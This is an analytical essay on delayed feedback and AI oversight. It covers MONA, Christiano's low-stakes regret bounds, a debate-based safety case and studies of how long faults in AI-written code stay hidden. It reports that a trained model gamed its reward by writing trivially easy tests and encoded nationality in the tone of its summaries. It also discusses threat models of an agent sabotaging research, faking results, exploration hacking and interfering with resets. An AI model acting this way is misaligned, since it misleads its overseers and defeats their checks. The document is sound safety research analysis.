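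*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding a model for the consequences of its actions can itself be dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps for later rewards, so a model can learn to use an early step to influence how people or programs will evaluate a later one. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be in future. The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens afterwards.

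In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

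The hints reappeared when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer foresight to hindsight feedback such as RLHS. But MONA and RLHS mainly address different problems. RLHS discourages a single answer that misleads the rater, which MONA can't prevent, while MONA discourages plans that manipulate the evaluation over several steps.

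An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. The researchers' example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

Both methods give the learner feedback without the ninety-day wait. But an overseer who has never heard of the database fault will approve the change that causes it, and the simulator will show the change working. Someone has to discover a new kind of slow fault from a real outcome before either method can teach a model to avoid it.

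### When the surrogate beats waiting

Let b be the bias of a surrogate, meaning the extra true loss per decision from using the policy that scores best on the surrogate instead of the policy with the lowest true loss. Over T decisions, this bias adds bT to the regret. More surrogate data can't reduce this amount, because it only makes the learner more certain of the wrong policy.

With i.i.d. losses, waiting for the true outcome has a fixed cost. If the learner does worse than the best policy by an average of Δ per decision until the first outcomes arrive, the wait adds Δ × d. Either way, the learner also needs some data to tell the policies apart. If that costs about the same in both cases, the surrogate beats waiting when bT is less than Δd, or

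b/Δ < d/T = latency / length of deployment.

In the earlier example with ten coding policies, an assistant that uses all ten equally while it waits has a Δ of 0.009, so a ninety-day wait adds 810 faults. The table gives the largest bias, in extra faults per 100,000 changes, at which the surrogate is still better.

| Latency of the true outcome | One-year deployment | Three-year deployment |
|---|---|---|
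| 1 day | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 days | 17 | 5.8 |
| 90 days | 222 | 74 |

If the true outcome is known within a day, almost any bias makes the surrogate a bad choice. If the outcome takes ninety days to appear, a surrogate is worth using for a year as long as it leads to no more than about one extra fault in 450 changes.

With adversarial losses, waiting for the outcomes adds about √(dT) to the regret, so using the surrogate gives lower regret if b is below √(d/T). This threshold is 0.05 for a latency of one day and 0.50 for ninety days. The comparison seems to favor the surrogate strongly only because it assumes that b stays small while everything else may change. In the adversarial case that Esposito and colleagues analyzed, the meaning of the signals can also change, and then they don't help.

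A company can also follow the surrogate for the first ninety days and the true outcomes after that, which limits the extra faults from the surrogate's bias to b × d. The table shows the extra faults over one year, excluding those made while telling the policies apart.

| Bias of the surrogate | Surrogate only | Waiting only | Surrogate, then outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 730 | 810 | 180 |
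| 0.01 (it favors an inferior policy) | 3,650 | 810 | 900 |

Combining early signals with late outcomes avoids most of the loss from waiting if the early signals are a good surrogate, and adds only 90 faults if they are a bad one. This works only if the company keeps collecting late outcomes and is willing to drop a policy whose early signals have been excellent for three months.

Measuring b also requires many late outcomes. If about 3% of changes are faulty, the company needs about 58,000 changes under each of two policies to measure a difference of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001. At 1,000 changes a day, this takes nearly four months, plus ninety days for the last outcomes to arrive. The bias can also grow in the meantime if the company trains a model on the surrogate. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between immediate ratings and true utility widened as training continued,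 so a measurement made before training would have been too low.

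## The low-stakes alignment argument when evidence comes late

AI safety researchers call a model aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend. A model that behaves well in training may still misbehave in situations its training didn't cover. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this problem largely disappears in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Developers can keep training the model on the decisions it actually faces, and a regret bound then limits the total harm it does while it adapts.

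Christiano explains his preference for regret bounds in an earlier essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*. The usual guarantee in machine learning covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Cases that arise after training normally come from a different distribution, but a regret bound still applies to them.

### From single decisions to total harm

The argument concerns a model that receives an input and produces an output in each of T rounds. It uses four quantities:

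- yₜ is the model's output in round t, and y*ₜ is the output of an aligned model of similar ability.
- Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the model produces output y in round t and an aligned model makes every later decision.
- ρ, the stakes bound, is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs in the same round.
- k is the retraining latency. Developers can train the model on all data up to round t before it makes decision t + k.

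The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would have achieved. Christiano gets there in four steps.

1. U₁(y*₁) is the utility of aligned decisions from the start, and U_T(y_T) is the utility the model actually achieves.
2. Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe the same course of events: the model's own outputs up to round t, then aligned ones.
3. If one adds up the differences Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all rounds, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, which leaves U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T). The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from single decisions.
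4. This sum is the model's regret against the aligned model. If the losses are convex and the aligned model stays fixed, gradient descent keeps it to order ρ√T when k = 1. Christiano expects larger values of k to work in basically the same way.

Suppose aligned decisions would make a three-step project worth $100,000. The coding assistant's first output lowers the achievable value to $98,000, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers it to $93,000. The shortfalls of $2,000, $0 and $5,000 add up to the project's total loss of $7,000.

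This scoring counts harm exactly once even when decisions interact. If the assistant makes a faulty change in March and builds a payment system on it in April, the March decision is charged only with the harm that would follow if an aligned model took over immediately. That model might have found the fault before building on it, so the rest of the harm counts against the April decision. When losses depend on earlier actions, ordinary regret doesn't measure what would have happened under the comparator, but regret does measure it here because each Uₜ already includes the later consequences.

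In Arora and colleagues' counterexample, the first action determines every later loss. This doesn't contradict Christiano's bound, because one decision then affects the utility of all T rounds, which makes ρ of order T and the bound useless. The bound is informative only if ρk, the most damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. The argument also assumes that the model can't corrupt its own training or seize resources within k decisions, so it doesn't cover catastrophes of that kind.

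The bound limits only the total regret, so good decisions can offset bad ones. Christiano's essay on online guarantees describes a predictor that gains a point whenever it predicts some trivial detail better than a human could, then loses a point by getting an important prediction wrong. It could fail on every prediction that matters and still match a human's overall record. A coding assistant could do the same if the company counted a formatting slip and a deleted customer record as one mistake each. Scoring by utility gives the deleted record more weight, and a small ρ ensures that no single decision matters much.

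The bound also doesn't limit when the harm occurs. Suppose it allows the assistant 600 more faults than the aligned model makes. If the assistant has made no more faults than the aligned model so far, all 600 extra faults could still occur in a single day.

Christiano's argument shows only that low stakes would let developers concentrate on finding a good objective. They would still need one. If safeguards forced every large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, no single decision would matter much, but an AI system could still do great harm if people couldn't understand what the pieces added up to.

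### The case for neural networks

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so step 4 has no proof for current AI systems. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway. Gradient descent may not find the best possible network, but this limits the aligned model as well as the actual one, so the relevant comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that is most of what the regret bound requires. He also said that the experiments he knew of were consistent with such a bound and that he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

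One objection is that the best learnable model may be the wrong standard. Without the assistant, a company would have its own engineers write the code, and they might do better than any model that training can find. Low regret against the best learnable model therefore wouldn't show that using the assistant was a good decision.

### Retraining latency and evidence latency

Christiano's k covers only the wait for retraining. His argument assumes a perfect objective, so that developers can calculate the utility of each output as soon as the model produces it. Evidence latency, the time until someone sees the harm and traces it to an action, doesn't appear in his formula. He acknowledges that nobody can really calculate these utilities, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that developers get no feedback about for years.

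Suppose the company has no such objective and must wait for outcomes. At Cursor's fastest pace of a new model every five hours, the coding assistant's k is about 208 changes. If outcomes take ninety days, the delay from a decision to a model trained on its outcome is 90,208 changes. Retraining accounts for only 0.2% of that delay, so speeding it up would barely shorten the wait.

The longer delay also changes whether the setting is low-stakes. If one change can do at most $1,000 of damage, ρk is $208,000 when the company can judge changes immediately and about $90 million when it has to wait for outcomes. The changes are equally dangerous in both cases, so a company can't classify a deployment as low-stakes by looking only at the damage a single action can do.

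The table compares Christiano's k√T with √(kT), the order of the best possible bound for a fixed delay. It uses 365,000 changes and losses between 0 and 1. Here k is the whole delay, including the wait for evidence.

| Whole delay | k | k√T | Per change | √(kT) | Per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 208 | 125,700 | 0.34 | 8,700 | 0.024 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 604,200 | 1.7 | 19,100 | 0.052 |
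| 90 days | 90,000 | 54 million | 149 | 181,200 | 0.50 |

No change can lose more than 1, so a bound above 1 per change is uninformative. The bound k√T is uninformative whenever k is larger than √T, which is about 604 changes here, or 14.5 hours of the assistant's work. With a delay of one day, it becomes informative only after a million changes, which take nearly three years. With a delay of ninety days, it takes 8.1 billion changes, or about 22,000 years.

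Heavier use widens the difference. With ten times as many changes a day, √(kT) per change stays the same, while k√T per change becomes about three times as large.

### Why k√T is looser than necessary

The same k√T bound arises when a learner ignores delay in choosing its step size. Smaller steps reduce the factor k to √k, as in Langford and colleagues' analysis of stale gradients. The method of rotating copies gives k√T only if we bound each copy's regret by √T, even though each copy makes only T/k decisions.

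Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, prove a lower bound of order √(dT) for any delay d and any number of rounds T. Weinberger and Ordentlich's earlier lower bound required the delay to divide the number of rounds. If the assistant works for a year with a one-day delay, and the width of the allowed set times the steepest slope is 1, the new lower bound is about 6,750 and the upper bound for gradient descent with smaller steps is about 27,000. The best achievable worst-case regret therefore lies between these figures, far below 604,200.

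Christiano presented k√T as a target, and replacing it with √(kT) strengthens his argument. His condition that ρk be small is still necessary, because the first k decisions come before any correction and can by themselves cause a loss of ρk under either formula.

### Judging decisions before their outcomes arrive

Christiano handles missing feedback by requiring only that the model do as well as an aligned model in expectation. An overseer scores each output by the consequences expected at the time, so the company can train the model without observing outcomes, and the delay shrinks to k again.

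The overseer would have to be very well informed. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a standard for a question-answering system, such as a team of people with AI assistance. The system's beliefs should "dominate" any beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the model it oversees. Suppose the overseer puts the risk of a slow fault at 20%, while the assistant's internal calculations imply 2%. If the overseer is dominant, its figure already takes into account any good evidence in the assistant's calculations, so a company that hears both figures should put the risk at 20%.

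This standard is subjective, because the company has to expect the overseer to be better informed but can't be certain of it. Christiano considers this enough, because concern about AI rests on reasons to expect something bad. An overseer who removes those reasons has answered the concern, although something bad may still happen. Whether an overseer meets the standard also depends on who is judging. A developer's engineers may trust an overseer that users have good reason to doubt, since the users may know things the overseer doesn't. Christiano thought none of the practical designs he listed would meet the standard without further mechanisms.

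With this lower goal, some slow faults no longer count as regret. A database command might corrupt records after three months in a way that neither the overseer nor an equally able aligned model could have foreseen. The aligned model would have taken the same risk, so the assistant's expected regret is zero, even though the company loses its records. Christiano's argument concerns harm from misalignment, so a company that wants to limit all harm needs more than low regret of this kind.

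One way to do such scoring is MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast of its usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy forecasts can work well. They suggest that developers could go as far as using prediction markets or whole research projects to produce the forecasts used in training. They also prove that a MONA model has no incentive to control what happens after its current step. However, it does have an incentive to influence the forecast, for instance by persuading a rater that a poor action will turn out well.

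Judging early fails when the overseer makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an overseer estimates the risk of a fault in each of 10,000 similar changes. If each estimate is wrong by about 10 percentage points in a random direction, the average estimate is wrong by only about 0.1 points. But if the overseer always misses the same fault because its harm shows late, averaging over more changes doesn't reduce the error.

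Training can also make such mistakes more common by rewarding answers that raters misjudge. Liang and colleagues found that customers' immediate ratings of the shopping assistant trained on simulated hindsight correlated with how well the customers actually did. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, they found no significant correlation (p = 0.47). An overseer relying on those ratings would have had little basis for telling that assistant's good advice from bad.

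Such errors remain until outcomes expose them. Early judgment therefore shortens the delay to k only for harm the overseer can foresee. For other harm, the delay still includes the full evidence latency.

### The debate safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used Christiano's argument in a proposal for overseeing AI systems that do research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

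The developers train the agent through debate. Two models argue over whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides who is right. To save effort, the debaters pursue only one line of argument, down to a small question the judge can settle. The training should make answering honestly the best strategy for both debaters. UK AISI's summary of the proposal distinguishes outer alignment (finding an objective that rewards the right behavior) from inner alignment (ensuring that the model pursues that objective in new situations). According to the summary, outer alignment plus continued training is sufficient when stakes are low.

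The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, in which it does one to two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. A separate "checker" model debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. The safety case then has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
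2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training, with an update every k steps, keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
4. An unacceptable outcome requires at least Z bad actions, and the agent can't take that many in one run at error rate ε.

Debate produces a verdict on every action without waiting for its consequences, so k has Christiano's original meaning here. The safety case relies on judging actions early and has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out in training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They also note that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend in a step-by-step argument. If a false result survives debate for either reason, it may be discovered only when later research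 fails to reproduce it.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound for imperfect oversight of order ρk√T + ρε′T, where T is the number of actions. Faster retraining reduces the first term but not the second, which grows in proportion to T. With ε′ = 0.001 and 365,000 actions a year, the second term grows by 365ρ each year.

The researchers say current techniques can't yet make the argument strong. A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. They know of no reliable way to rule this out.

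### Counting bad actions

The fourth claim depends on arithmetic about error rates. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 20. The expected number of errors is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.35%.

An error rate is an average, however, and the same average can hide very different patterns:

| Pattern of errors | Expected errors per run | Chance of 20 or more in a run |
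|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% of actions | 10 | 0.35% |
| 1% of actions in one run out of ten, none in the others | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2% of actions in half of the runs, none in the others | 10 | 26% |
| Exactly 20 errors in every second run | 10 | 50% |
| Every action in one run out of 1,000, none in the others | 10 | 0.1% |

The patterns in the middle three rows are far more likely to reach 20 errors than independent errors are. Uneven rates could arise by accident, for example if the agent has a blind spot about one research topic. The fourth row shows the worst pattern, in which a model trying to cause harm makes all its errors in every second run. The chance of reaching 20 errors can't exceed 50%, because the average would then be above 10. In the last row, reaching 20 errors is less likely than with independent errors, but a bad run contains 10,000 errors.

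Buhl and colleagues account for the severity of errors by assuming that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, as if the agent were as hostile and capable as its error rate allows. They also recommend using probability distributions for ε and Z, which could reflect uneven error rates if the developers knew about them.

If evidence of sabotage takes ninety days to appear, two runs a day add up to 180 runs before then. Even if errors are independent, the chance that at least one run has 20 or more errors rises from 0.35% for a single run to about 46% for all 180. This is still easy to fix when runs are isolated. If the developers can make sabotage harder, so that it takes 25 bad actions instead of 20, the chance over all 180 runs falls below 1%.

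If bad actions accumulate across runs, a slightly higher Z no longer helps. The expected number of errors over ninety days is 1,800, and the agent reaches 20 after about two runs (one day). To keep the expected number at 10 over the ninety days, the developers would need an error rate 180 times lower, about 5.6 errors per million actions.

Buhl and colleagues warn that an agent might sabotage research subtly over a long period, for instance with statements that are misleading but not technically false. Resetting the data center makes this sabotage harder to coordinate. But the agent might interfere with the reset, and separate copies might pursue the same plan without communicating because they are the same model. A company would also build on accepted papers in later research, so the effects of misleading statements could accumulate even after a perfect reset. Buhl and colleagues suggest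 additional measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods.

### When the best policy changes

The bounds so far compare the learner with one fixed policy. Christiano's comparator is the aligned counterpart of the current model, so it changes as the model becomes more capable. He suggests that similar methods can give regret bounds for such a comparator. One could instead compare every decision with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects this to be harder.

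Online learning theory handles a changing comparator with dynamic regret:

Dynamic regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ), with both sums running from t = 1 to T,

where the comparator uₜ may be different in every round. No learner can match a comparator that changes freely, so the bounds depend on its path length P, the total distance it moves.

Delay makes it harder to follow a moving comparator, because late outcomes reflect where the best setting used to be. Wan and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-case dynamic regret is of order √(dT(P + 1)), where d is the maximum delay and the allowed set has width 1. Suppose the best setting repeatedly stays fixed for L rounds and then jumps across the set. Each stretch adds about √(dL) to the regret, so the T/L stretches add up to T√(d/L). When L is no longer than the delay, this is of order T. Wan and colleagues also prove that, once the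 delay exceeds the time between jumps, every algorithm can suffer regret of at least 0.35 per round, for losses with a slope of at most 1.

Suppose the assistant moves to a new kind of project every two months and the best setting jumps each time, which makes five jumps a year. With a one-day delay, the bound is about 46,800, or 0.13 per change, compared with 0.052 for a fixed comparator. With a ninety-day delay, longer than any of the projects, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

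In the earlier example, a coin flip each quarter decides which of two ways to write database code fails, and the assistant's ordinary regret over a year was 67,500. Dynamic regret measures the assistant against a comparator that switches to the right method each quarter and so makes no faulty changes. The assistant's dynamic regret is therefore all 180,000 of its expected faulty changes. That is half of the year's work, and the share stays the same in later years.

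The basic algorithm of Wan and colleagues takes one gradient step for each late report, in order of arrival. The best step size depends on how much the comparator moves, which isn't known in advance. Their improved version therefore runs several learners with different step sizes (11 for a year of the assistant's work) and gives more weight to those that have done well on the outcomes received so far. If reports arrive in the same order as the decisions, the average delay replaces the maximum delay in the bound.

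*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removed the condition about order. Its method penalizes the learner for changing its setting, and the penalty grows with the number of missing gradients, so the learner moves less while its backlog is large. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order √((M² + MP)(T + D)), where D is the total delay and M is the comparator's greatest distance from the origin. For the mixture of 900 page changes and 100 database changes a day, with five jumps and M = 1, this is about 147,000, or 0.40 per change. A bound based on the maximum delay would be about 444,000, which is more than the number of changes.

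A late outcome can still be useful if something relevant has stayed the same since the action. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) observe that learning is impossible if the environment changes about as fast as outcomes arrive, because the outcomes are already obsolete. But a learner can follow the changes through early signals if the relation between signals and outcomes stays the same. In their experiments, this approach worked where existing methods failed. For the coding assistant, a certain kind of database warning might predict corruption in every project, even though projects differ in which warnings they produce.

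### Models replaced before their evidence arrives

Developers add to the movement by replacing the model. If a model stays in use for R days and outcomes take L days to appear, only decisions from its first R − L days produce outcomes while it is still in use. The table shows these decisions as a share of all its decisions, leaving out retraining time.

| Time in use | Outcomes after 1 day | Outcomes after 90 days |
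|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 98% | 0% |
| 120 days | 99% | 25% |
| 1 year | 99.7% | 75% |

The five-hour row corresponds to Cursor's fastest updates. Anthropic released two versions of Opus less than four months apart, between November 2025 and February 2026. If a kind of fault took ninety days to appear, at most the faults from the earlier version's first month could have appeared before the later version was available.

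Some evidence about a model stays useful after the model is replaced. If developers learn late that a code change corrupted a database, they can still train the next model not to write such code. In Christiano's terms, they have learned the utility of an output for a given input, which is useful for any model that might produce the same output.

The report can't reveal new faults in code that only the new model would write. Christiano's essay on online guarantees describes this as the difference between judging a policy from existing data and having to try it out. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies if existing data are enough, but generally in proportion to their number if the learner has to try each one. A new model that makes mostly the old mistakes is close to the first case, while one that makes new kinds of mistakes is closer to the second. With a ninety-day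 latency and a new release every sixty days, the developers would have replaced that model, too, before any of its own slow faults appeared.

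## How long faults stay hidden in AI code, research and advice

The ninety-day latency in the coding assistant example is an assumption. Measured latencies for real code, research and advice run from one day to several years. Few of them cover the full evidence latency, from an action until someone sees the harm and traces it back. Some studies measure the time until a line of code disappears, others the time until a journal retracts a paper, and many end after a few weeks or months, around the limit of the researchers' funding or patience.

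### What becomes of AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 302,600 commits (saved sets of code changes) that five AI coding assistants made in 6,299 public GitHub projects. The researchers identified these commits by traces the tools leave, such as an author address belonging to Anthropic. They ran static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without executing it, on the versions before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the AI if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still in the project's latest version.

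They identified 484,366 issues, which came from 9.1% of the commits. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present.

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues left is about the same at every age, as if most issues disappeared within weeks and the rest stayed indefinitely. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the smallest share left.

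The youngest group also gives a rough upper limit on how long the typical issue lasts. If its ages are spread evenly over 91 days and half of all issues disappear within m days, then at least half of the issues younger than m days are still present, and these make up at least m/182 of the group. Since only 21.3% of the group is still present, m is at most 39 days. This assumes that the groups differ only in age, which is doubtful because the AI models and the projects using them changed over the period.

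The time faults last varies widely from case to case. In the document tool Stirling-PDF, the maintainer removed an unused variable one day after Claude introduced it. GitHub Copilot used an undefined constant in Intel's librealsense, which caused errors for just over three weeks, and a similar mistake by the agent Devin lasted 42 days in the web-scraping tool firecrawl. In December 2024 Devin also wrote a web request with no time limit, which can make a program wait forever, and nobody had fixed it when the researchers checked.

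Most of the issues would never hurt anyone. Liu and colleagues classify 89.3% of them as code smells, which make code harder to maintain, 6.0% as correctness issues and 4.7% as security issues. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Even a security issue is only a suspicious pattern, and it does no harm unless an attacker can reach it. Static analysis can also miss a serious fault, such as a command that looks normal but corrupts records after three months.

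An issue's disappearance also doesn't prove that anyone noticed it, since developers may have deleted the file or rewritten it for another reason. The researchers scanned side branches too, so some of the code may never have reached a project's main version. When they checked 99 issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms, and the label "present" or "gone" was wrong for about 15%.

### Reverts as a sign of harm

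A revert, in which developers undo a change they had accepted, is better evidence of a fault because someone decided the project was better off without the change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI agents and human developers, and followed for 90 days the 26,283 that were accepted and had complete records.

| Who wrote the change | Reverted within 90 days |
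|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Codex may have received easier tasks, since users chose which agent to use for each task. All the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the table covers agents several model generations old.

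Kraishan detected reverts by searching the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This method misses faulty changes that developers quietly rewrite, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. Developers also revert sound changes, for example when plans change. A revert rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of harmful changes.

Other studies of agents from 2025 also found that their code did not visibly break more often than human code. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 AI-written and 508 human-written files for at least six months. Developers and agents made 0.36 bug fixes per AI-written file and 0.56 per human-written one. Sawada and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of quality, because developers may avoid changing code they find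 hard to understand, and some of the files may hardly be used.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with the same number from humans. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. Researchers usually find the change that introduced a bug by working back from the fix, so such counts exclude bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

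*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that pays for unlimited AI use. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their accepted pull requests within a year. Output per developer nearly doubled in the tenth month after the request, and by then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The share of changes that developers reverted stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after acceptance.

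Because output doubled while the share of changes reverted stayed flat, twice as many changes were reverted. There may also have been twice as many hidden faults, and the company's early checks had become weaker. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, so approval, one of the company's surrogates for good code, may have changed in meaning during the study. Output reached double only in the last month of the data, so faults that take a long time to show had almost no time to appear in the additional changes.

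### Faults that take longer than ninety days

Kraishan's follow-up would miss any fault that first appears after day 90. Correcting for this cut-off requires knowing what share of faults appears before it. Nobody can know this yet for AI-written code, because most of it is too new. Older code, written mostly by humans, offers some guidance.

Frank Li and Vern Paxson studied fixes for more than 3,000 security flaws in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). The median flaw had been in the code for 438 days when developers fixed it. If flaws come to light at a constant rate with that median, the share that appears within ninety days is

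1 − 2^(−90/438) ≈ 0.13.

A company that had heard of 10 such flaws after ninety days should therefore expect about 75 in the end.

GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) gives a much longer figure, with security flaws typically going undetected for 218 weeks in data up to September 2020. With that as the median, only 4% of flaws would appear within ninety days. GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the period. It counted from the earliest version listed as affected in a security notice, but notices often list every version up to the fixed one, and the flaw may have entered the code much later. After disclosure, developers typically needed 4.4 weeks to release a fix, and GitHub took another 10 weeks to alert the projects that used the flawed code. Discovery therefore accounted for over nine-tenths of the total time.

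How long a fault seems to stay hidden also depends on when researchers start counting. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs until one causes a crash. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) cites an earlier study that used only the service's own records and put the median time to detection at 5 days. Keller and colleagues traced each bug back to the commit that probably introduced it and found that the median bug had existed for 324 days. A likely reason is that many bugs were already in a project before the service could detect them.

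Once OSS-Fuzz had detected a bug, developers fixed it in a median of 2 days. Unlike slow data corruption, a crash comes with the exact input that caused it, so developers can reproduce the problem immediately.

Whoever made a mistake may not learn from it, even when it is fixed quickly. Of the 8,099 bugs that Keller and colleagues could trace to a developer, only 45.9% were fixed by that developer. Similarly, an AI system doesn't learn from its faulty code if engineers correct the code but never add the case to its training data. The feedback delay is then infinite for the learner, even if the company fixed the fault within days.

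### Faster discovery, slower repair

In 2026 AI systems began to find hidden flaws far faster than human researchers had. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

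Logic bugs, where a program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules, are harder to find than crashes and more like the coding assistant's slow faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs from four software projects. The models received the source code without the fix and had to produce an input that exposed the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

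The newer models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these bugs. Anthropic therefore asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and nine of the 21 were unfamiliar to all three models. The models found 0, 1 and 5 of those nine, so the improvement is real, though smaller than the full test suggests.

The test also showed that slow faults are harder to find when the reviewer doesn't know what rule the code is supposed to obey. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule. A company that wants AI reviewers to catch corrupted records before customers do would therefore gain a lot from writing down the rules its records must always follow.

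The largest effort so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gives selected organizations access to the Mythos models to search critical software for flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, these organizations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October.

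Repair has been much slower, at least where outsiders can measure it. Anthropic (2026) states on its public dashboard that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers had no recorded fix. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

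Most of the ledger's 37,966 findings had not yet reached a maintainer who could fix them, so VulnCheck, a security company, is too harsh when it compares the 217 fixes with all of them and calls the result a staggering failure. Of the flaws that had reached such a maintainer, 4% were fixed according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard. Both figures may be too low because some maintainers release fixes without announcing them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

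VulnCheck's other evidence is more troubling for Anthropic. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Someone has to read every report to find out which ones matter, so false alarms delay the repair of real flaws. Duplicates in the ledger also rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the same flaw.

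If all 629 patches on the dashboard came after the project started in April, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take about four years, even with no new reports. Repairs were also slow before AI was used to find bugs. In GitHub's data, users resolved only about 30% of security alerts within a month of receiving them, even though a fixed version was already available.

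Slow repair does not have to delay training the next model, but it leaves users exposed for longer. So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that the company was credited with finding, and knew of attacks using two of them.

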